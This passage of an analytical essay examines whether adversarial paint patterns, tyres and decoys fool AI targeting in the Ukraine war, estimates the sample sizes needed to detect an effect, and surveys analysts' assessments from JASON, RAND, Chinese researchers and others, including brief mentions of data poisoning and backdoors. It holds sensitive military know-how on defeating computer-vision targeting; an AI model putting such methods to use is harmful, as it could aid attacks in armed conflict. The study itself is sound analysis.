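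Her remark is weaker evidence than the headline implies. It supports the claim that tyres can confuse models, but not the claim that they saved a bomber. She did not name Russia in that passage, although the moderator had just brought up Russian tactics, and she did not say that any weapon had missed. She may have known of tests, but she gave no figures.

It is uncertain whether this case even involves a model. A seeker that compares pictures with a stored library doesn't have to use a trained network, and the published accounts of the Neptune and Storm Shadow don't make clear which method those missiles use. No one claims that Russia positioned the tyres by calculating what would fool a seeker.

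The outcome of one large attack is known. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched more than 100 FPV drones from trucks hidden inside Russia. The drones damaged and destroyed aircraft at four air bases, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). The Insider noted that the bombers had little protection beyond car tyres, and The Moscow Times (2025) described footage of drones attacking the Tu-95s' wings.

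The attack does not show that the tyres failed against image recognition. According to CEPA, an American think tank, operators steered the drones towards weak points that planners had marked in advance, such as fuel tanks and wing roots. CEPA thought that AI might have guided the last seconds but found no direct evidence. In a statement quoted by National Security Journal, Ukraine's security service said it had combined AI algorithms with manual control. A pilot can recognise a bomber covered in tyres, and if software took over after he had picked a spot on the wing, it may only have tracked that spot rather than identified the aircraft.

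The table adds the plastic sheeting that people in Zaporizhzhia put around propane tanks after a Russian drone strike in July 2026.

| Case | Did the weapon rely on a model? | Did someone design the pattern against it? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes against Hornets | Often, usually with an operator | No evidence | Unknown |
| Tyres against missiles | Uncertain | No evidence | Unknown |
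| Tyres against FPV drones | Perhaps in the last seconds | No evidence | Drones still hit the aircraft |
| Sheeting against the Russian drone | Yes, according to Ukrainian experts | Perhaps against its list of targets | Unknown |

### Why the answers stay hidden

Both sides have reasons to keep quiet about a pattern that works. A Ukrainian developer who found that stripes defeated his detector would retrain it without telling anyone, because an announcement would encourage the Russians to paint every truck. A Russian officer who found this would also keep quiet, to delay the retraining. If a pattern doesn't work, the Ukrainians may still say nothing so that the Russians keep using it. Brave1's refusal to comment is therefore to be expected whether or not the patterns work.

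The Azov officer would not name some of the drones and communication systems his unit used, but he expected to discuss them once Russia had shot down or captured one. If developers treat weaknesses in their models the same way, the public will hear about a successful adversarial pattern only after it has stopped being useful.

The lack of footage from strike drones slows retraining and also leaves outsiders without evidence. Azov has fitted some Hornets with Starlink satellite terminals, so Ukraine may have video of striped trucks that the software failed to mark, but only from flights where the link kept working.

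The Azov officer listed several Russian defences that could also cause a miss: nets, interceptor drones, observation posts and people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. He attributed only about 10% of counter-drone work to electronic warfare. A hit is ambiguous too, because a human operator may have spotted a truck that the detector missed.

The public record consists largely of successful strikes. In Censor.NET's *Kamikaze drone flies along road and attacks enemy truck head-on*, for example, a driver in the opposite lane happened to be filming when a Hornet drone struck a Ural truck. He would have had no reason to post the video if the drone had flown past.

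A record of hits alone can hide even a large benefit. Suppose one truck in ten is striped and the paint halves its chance of being hit. Of 130 hits in a month, about 7 would be on striped trucks, compared with 13 if the paint did nothing. Someone who collected videos of the hits would see seven striped trucks on fire and might conclude that the paint was useless. To recognise the benefit, he would have to know what share of all trucks was striped, which only the Russian army could tell him. Even then, if the paint did nothing, chance would still produce seven or fewer such hits in about one month in twenty.

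### How many trucks a test would need

An army that knew the fate of every truck could compare the losses of painted and unpainted ones. The number of trucks it would need in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of unpainted trucks lost during the test and p₂ the share of painted ones. The factor 7.85 reflects two common standards. A useless pattern should appear to make a difference only 5% of the time (the significance level), and the test should detect a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time (its power). If paint reduces losses from 10% to 9%, the calculation is

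7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500

| Losses without paint | Losses with paint | Trucks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | About 13,500 |
| 10% | 7.5% | About 2,000 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |

A very effective pattern might reduce total losses by only one percentage point. Suppose that drones relying on their detectors cause one loss in five, while pilots, artillery and mines cause the rest. A pattern that prevents half of the losses to those drones would reduce total losses from 10% to 9%. Halving a detector's successes would be an impressive laboratory result, but confirming the resulting fall in losses on the road would take 27,000 trucks.

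Those trucks would suffer about 2,570 losses during the test. Tochnyi located 130 strikes in May. Even if each had destroyed a truck and half of all trucks were painted, losses at that rate would take about 20 months to reach that total. Ukraine would probably have retrained its detectors long before then. A fall from 10% to 5% would show up after about 65 losses, or two weeks at the same rate, so an army with good records could notice an effect that large.

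The records would also have to come from comparable trucks. Commanders would paint the trucks on the most dangerous roads first. If 15% of unpainted trucks on those roads are lost and the paint reduces this to 12%, the paint will still seem to increase losses when painted trucks are compared with unpainted ones on safer roads, where 8% are lost. Randomly choosing which trucks to paint would prevent this error, but a commander may not want to leave half of a threatened convoy unpainted.

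Testing the detector directly is much easier. If it marks 90% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones, the formula gives only about 29 views of each kind, with every view from a separate approach. Ukraine could run this test on its own roads with a truck and white paint, but Russia would need the Hornet's software. The test would show whether the stripes fool the detector, but not how many trucks they save once operators and other weapons are involved.

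### What would count as evidence

A recovered flight log would be the best evidence that a drone relied on its model. It could show that the link was down, that the detector was choosing among the vehicles in view, and how it scored each one. If plain trucks scored 0.8 and one painted with stripes on the same road scored 0.3, the paint probably affected the detector's choice.

Investigators would need the design files or a credible account from the workshop to show that someone designed a pattern against the model. Identical markings on many trucks would be a useful clue, because an optimised design has to be copied accurately, while improvised markings vary. But an ordinary stencil issued by the army would also produce identical markings. To find out whether the pattern reduced losses, investigators would need loss records for painted and plain trucks that used the same roads in the same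 weeks.

Ukrainian training data could provide weaker evidence. Thousands of labelled pictures of striped trucks would show that developers took the paint seriously enough to retrain against it. But they might have retrained only as a precaution, so the pictures would not show that any drone had missed.

A photograph of a striped truck proves that somebody painted it. It suggests that the painter thought the stripes might help, or wanted the enemy to think so, but it doesn't answer any of the three questions.

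The absence of confirmed cases is also weak evidence, and its strength depends on how likely a success would be to become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an army has already used an optimised pattern successfully, and that such a success would become known one time in ten. If he hears of none, the chance falls only to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 28%

If four in five successes would become known, the same lack of reports reduces the chance to 8%. A pattern that protected thousands of trucks for months would be hard to hide, since drone crews, drivers and people living along the road would all see it. But if an army painted a pattern on three air-defence radars, it could have worked all summer without anyone outside the two armies hearing of it.

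## What defence analysts have concluded since 2017

Armies disclose little about what works in combat, but analysts in several countries have published assessments of how much adversarial attacks matter to armed forces. Their conclusions conflict: a Chinese researcher argued in 2022 that such attacks could halt an entire air operation, while the RAND team called the ones it studied "infeasible in most cases". Most of the analysts reasoned from published papers, and only the RAND team tested patterns on a real vehicle.

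### Early warnings

The earliest of these assessments, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), treated adversarial attacks as a sign of immature engineering. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, wrote it in response to a broad question from the Pentagon about the state of AI research. The report uses an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added faint noise computed from the gradient, the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though people still saw a panda.

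JASON explained that a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a single point in a space with three million dimensions. The borders between labels in such a space are too intricate to map, so the network will always get some pockets of images wrong. Some commercial users might tolerate such mistakes, but JASON thought they would probably be intolerable in military systems. It listed "attackability", along with reliability and maintainability, among the problems not yet solved for deep networks, and suggested building the networks into larger systems whose other parts supervise them.

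This argument shows that the mistakes exist, but not that an enemy can exploit them. JASON did not discuss how an enemy would get the noise into a picture taken by somebody else's camera. The group also had little information about military systems. Its briefings were unclassified and came mostly from academics, and nobody told it about the Pentagon's own development programmes.

Another piece of JASON's advice could make attacks easier. It suggested that the Pentagon save effort by taking public networks and retraining only the top few layers. Wang, Yao and colleagues' attack, which used the original public network, worked best on classifiers built this way.

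By 2019, the discussion had moved from engineering to security, and *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) addressed policymakers directly. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, it claims that the best AI methods are systematically vulnerable to a new type of cyberattack, the "artificial intelligence attack", in which an adversary manipulates a system for a malicious purpose. This definition specifies the attacker's aim but not the method, so it could cover a cardboard box as well as a computed pattern.

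Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has also complained that policymakers pay too little attention to the risk of someone hacking AI. According to the CSET article that quotes him, an attacker can succeed without access to the network the AI runs on. Lohn co-wrote the RAND report, which found little risk in attacks that hide objects. The two positions are compatible, because hiding objects from a sensor is only one way to attack an AI system.

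In July 2022, CSET and Stanford University brought experts together to discuss how far ordinary cybersecurity procedures can handle weaknesses in AI. According to CSET (2023), they also discussed what prevents people from sharing accurate information about such weaknesses. Similar barriers to sharing information affect most of the published evidence about military AI.

### An argument from the enemy's motives

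In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Elie Alhajjar (2022), a mathematician at the US Military Academy at West Point, argued that an enemy in war has the time, energy and ability to design noise that fools a classifier. He conceded that one might expect such attacks to be rare in everyday life, because this noise is far from random. Armies particularly want to send robots into places the enemy controls, since these are the most dangerous for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most influence there over what the robots' sensors record.

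The point about enemy territory is a good one because an army that holds a road can paint every truck on it and put up whatever it likes beside it, all without access to the camera's pixels. But holding the road doesn't let the army control the drone's distance or angle, or find out which model the drone carries.

Alhajjar ran no experiments and relied on published demonstrations, such as a classifier that mistook a school bus for an ostrich after small pixel changes, and driving software that swerved into the wrong lane because of a few pieces of tape. His military examples are hypothetical: an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for hostile ones, and a model that labels an enemy fighter jet a bird. He doesn't explain how an enemy would cause either error.

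He recommended training models on altered images and keeping people involved, since they can recognise an attack and correct the system. Human involvement would help with the friendly vehicles if someone has to approve the strike, but it would help less with the jet, because people might not check an object that the software has labelled as a bird.

### A wargame with an assumed effect

Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, tried to work out what an attack would do to a whole operation. Yuwei Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, started from the kill chain, the six steps into which US doctrine divides an attack on a target. Its total duration is

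T = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

Armies hope that AI will shorten the data-heavy steps of the kill chain. Chen argued that adversarial patterns would lengthen them again. If the attacking force can never identify its target, T(fix) is infinite and the force cannot complete the chain.

Chen tested the idea with the wargame software Command: Modern Operations. A blue force with reconnaissance satellites, an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone, an early-warning aircraft and F-35 fighters attacked a red airfield, which had F-22 fighters and air defences. The airfield was plain in one game and carried adversarial patterns in the other.

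| | Plain airfield | Airfield with patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it precisely | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the operation | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Blue destroyed the target | Blue abandoned the attack |

In the second game, the drone recognised the target only from about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km), where red's air defences quickly shot it down.

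No other assessment reports such a large effect, but Chen assumed that the pattern would impair the drone's performance and did not run a detector on any images. A coefficient in the game determined how well the drone could detect and identify the target. Chen set it to 1 for the plain airfield and to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 for the patterned one. If the coefficient is the share of detections that remain, this range leaves out weak patterns. The largest net effect that Shrestha and colleagues found against a detector, 2.6 percentage points, would correspond to about 0.97, which is above Chen's range.

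A net or fog that made the airfield equally hard to recognise would have given the same result. The game is therefore evidence that hiding a target is useful, but not that adversarial patterns can hide it. An airfield is also an odd choice of target, because it doesn't move. The blue commander even knew from other intelligence that there was a target in the area.

Chen's formula also omits the attacker's alternatives. If several sources can identify the target, the step takes only as long as the fastest one needs:

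T(fix) = the smallest of T(detector), T(radar), T(analyst)

Suppose a pattern permanently defeats the detector, but radar can find the target in an hour and an analyst looking at the pictures can find it in 10 minutes. Finding the target then takes 10 minutes. That delay could save a truck that is about to drive off, but it wouldn't save an airfield.

### RAND's verdict and its limits

Zhang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in the same year. They found that many attacks designed to hide objects currently have little real-world relevance because they are so hard to carry out. This conclusion combines three rather different findings.

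| Sensor | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Camera | Patterns have limited effect because they work only at certain image sizes |
| Imaging radar | Apart from digital attacks, AI doesn't seem to add a weakness that an enemy would exploit |
| Radio intercepts of speech | Crude changes are reliable, but computed attacks are improving and could add risk |

The report is much less reassuring about speech than its headline suggests. Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on speech recognition could be approaching practical use and called them potentially "devastating". They based this mostly on attacks that other researchers had published, since their own computed attack did less damage than static.

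The report's verdict covers only attempts to hide something, so it gives an army no reason to worry less about decoys or digital attacks. The researchers left out decoys, such as inflatable tanks, and other ways of creating false targets, partly for lack of time and resources and partly because of their sponsor's preference. They noted that false targets would give the defender examples for immediate retraining, but didn't test how quickly that would help. They also left out digital attacks, which change data after a sensor has recorded it (by hacking a video feed, for example), though they called these a large attack surface.

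The verdict on cameras also assumes that the enemy looks from far away. The researchers compared the scale of their own test, with a drone about 400 metres from the Jeep, with what they considered a plausible operation, in which the sensor is about 250 km from its target. With the same lens, a pattern would have to be

250,000 / 400 = 625

times as wide to fill as many pixels. This difference is one reason they thought a pattern might have to be as large as a football field. The Hornet, in contrast, acquires trucks from a distance similar to that in the desert test. RAND's patches failed there too, but for a strike drone the remedy might be a somewhat larger pattern instead of an absurdly large one.

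Their conclusion that using several sensors would defeat an attack has less support than their other conclusions, because none of their experiments combined sensors. They relied on earlier research on combining models, an interview with an expert at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Uber accident, in which several sensors failed together.

According to the notes, RAND's team reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce some others, whose inventors it suspected of reporting only their best examples. This supports the sceptic's case, but the report doesn't identify the attacks that failed, so other researchers can't check whether the fault lay with the original work or with RAND's attempt to repeat it.

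Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to ask, for each AI system, whether an enemy would want to interfere with it, what the enemy could plausibly do, what that would cost the enemy, and what countermeasures would cost. They also recommended following the academic literature and reproducing new attacks. This is easier than keeping up with cyberattacks because most researchers who develop adversarial attacks publish them.

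### How RAND's figures travelled

Patrick Hinton, a serving officer in Britain's Royal Artillery, argues that it is very difficult to move an adversarial attack from the laboratory to a battlefield. His article for the Alan Turing Institute, *Adversarial AI* (2023), begins with an imagined squadron of fighter jets on a rural airfield. Coloured patches on the jets stop the enemy's software from marking them, so no analyst sees them. But most researchers had only pasted patches onto still images, whereas a drone flying over an airfield films the jets from many angles. Designing a separate pattern for each target would also be uneconomical unless the target was particularly valuable.

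Hinton's most striking figures match RAND's, including patches the size of football fields and a model that correctly identifies a vehicle every 3.3 seconds. He presents the 3.3 seconds as an experimental finding, but RAND calculated it for a hypothetical pattern. Hinton has worked with air defences and drones, and his judgement is useful, but his article adds no independent evidence for these figures.

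He was also less dismissive than the word "overhyped" suggests. He thought adversarial attacks could become a significant vulnerability of future AI systems, and reported research that found no defence that could withstand specialised attacks.

Two months later, *Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called such attacks an existential threat to AI. It argued that they could be worse than unintended harms such as bias, because few defences work and most leading companies don't prioritise the problem. It defined an attack as any intentional misuse or manipulation of AI by bad actors to impair it or cause harm. This definition includes a criminal using an unaltered model for fraud, a threat to which Hinton's doubts about patches on jets don't apply.

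### Chinese plans against military AI

Chinese military writers also define attack broadly, but they are planning to carry out such attacks. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, argued in May 2025 that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

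| Target | Methods | Adversarial attack in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, corrupted examples, coatings and emitters that make a vehicle resemble another type | Only if someone tunes them against a model |
| Algorithms | Specially crafted inputs, logic tricks, interference with the reward signals that guide a system | The crafted inputs, if someone optimises them |
| Computing power | Missile strikes and cyberattacks on data centres, floods of electromagnetic noise | No |

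A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists adversarial attacks on machine-learning models, along with data pollution and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. Chinese researchers are therefore considering optimised patterns, but these are only a small part of what Defense One describes.

In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, an artillery force called Red put out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The opposing force, Blue, used AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and revealed its own positions. By the time the exercise stopped, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's artillery units. This is the Red commander's account of his own success, and it doesn't show how many of the wrong targets the AI chose or how many Blue's officers would have chosen without it. Still, it describes an army using false targets against AI-assisted targeting,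 the problem RAND left for future work, although nobody seems to have optimised the decoys against a model.

Chinese companies sell equipment for the same purpose. Most of it is conventional, such as camouflage that works against cameras, heat sensors and radar, and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. RealAI's product RealSafe is closer to an adversarial attack because it automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model. The company markets it as a defence, but an army could use such a tool to learn how to attack.

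PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned in April 2025 that Chinese commanders could become dependent on AI and act on biases in its training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers practise overruling bad advice. This suggests that the Chinese military probably considers its own AI systems vulnerable.

These plans are good evidence that China's armed forces intend to deceive enemy AI, but they don't show that an optimised pattern works. Their emphasis on coatings, decoys and jamming even fits the sceptic's premise that cheaper methods exist.

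### Defences and the risk of escalation

DARPA created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against many kinds of attack. According to Hinton, earlier defences worked only against specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance. Defense One recommends building on several American programmes, including GARD and TrojAI, which looks for backdoors in models. It also calls for regular tests in which a friendly team plays the enemy, instead of one-off demonstrations, and for real and fake targets in every major exercise. Such exercises would test the people and the other sensors as well as the model, which GARD's focus on robust models would not do alone.

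In December 2025, The Forge, a website of Australia's defence department, published Shaza Arif's essay *Understanding Adversarial AI*, which considers how adversarial attacks could affect a whole country's decisions. Australia tries to deter enemies by convincing them that an attack would fail. Arif points out that deterrence depends on careful judgements about the other side's intentions and chances of success. A government misled by a manipulated radar picture or mislabelled image might escalate a conflict by mistake. Even a deception that an analyst would discover within an hour could be dangerous if a leader acts first.

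The argument is plausible but untested. Arif cites articles rather than experiments, and describes what would happen if armies turned adversarial AI into a weapon without giving an example of one that has. Arif does recognise a difficulty with Alhajjar's advice to keep people involved, because armies want AI for its speed and waiting for a person loses some of that speed. Arif also recommends sensors that are independent of one another, wargames that include adversarial attacks, and arrangements for hostile states to tell each other quickly about anomalous behaviour.

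### Why the assessments disagree

| Assessment | What counts as an attack | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Small changes to pixels | A published example and expert briefings | Such errors are likely intolerable in military systems |
| Alhajjar | Any input designed to cause a mistake | Published papers | A tangible threat |
| Chen | Textures or lights on a target | A wargame with an assumed effect | Can interrupt the whole kill chain |
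| Zhang and colleagues | Computed attempts to hide objects or speakers | Field tests, simulations and analysis | Infeasible in most cases |
| Hinton | Altered inputs, poisoned training data and copying of models | Published research, including RAND's figures | Very difficult on a battlefield |
| Arif | Altered inputs, poisoned training data and extraction of information | Published articles | Could mislead commanders and cause escalation |

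How analysts define an attack explains their scepticism better than whether they ran experiments. Hinton ran none and was nearly as doubtful as RAND, though he relied partly on its results. The sceptical conclusions are mainly about patterns that have to hide a real object from a sensor, while most of the warnings also cover poisoned data, stolen models or altered files.

Two sceptical accounts appear to contradict each other but can both be right, because they define patching differently. Zhang and colleagues wrote for RAND that an army can fix most weaknesses with a software patch once it notices an attack, by which they meant retraining a model to recognise a particular disguise. Hinton wrote that patching doesn't work for machine-learning models, but was thinking of a model that learned from corrupted data, which developers have to retrain from an earlier, clean version.

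Authors also draw different conclusions from the same experiment. Chen and Zhang's team at RAND both cite a 2021 paper by Haifeng Li and others, who altered radar images so that a network misidentified the vehicles in them. Chen treats it as a successful attack on a military task. Zhang's team agrees that the attack worked but points out that it was only digital. They disagree about whether it matters that an enemy would first need access to the system that carries the images.

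RAND also asked a narrower question than the analysts who issued the warnings. It assessed whether AI gives an enemy an opportunity that he would use when he has other methods. If a transmitter can hide a truck from both a radar's software and its human analysts, RAND attributes the weakness to the radar, not the AI. Alhajjar and Arif ask whether AI can fail under attack. A commander needs that answer to decide whether to trust a target list, but an official deciding how much to spend on defences against optimised patterns needs RAND's.

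RAND, Chen and Alhajjar also have different military systems in mind. In RAND's scenario, three kinds of sensor search for one valuable object and people review every positive detection. Chen assumes that AI modules handle many of the steps and that an attack on a target stalls if one of them can't recognise it. Alhajjar includes autonomous weapons in enemy territory. His assumptions are the closest to a drone that loses its link and chooses a truck as its target without an operator, but he has no evidence that a pattern would fool such a drone. RAND has evidence from a real vehicle, but only for a small number of patches and for models that were not in military use.
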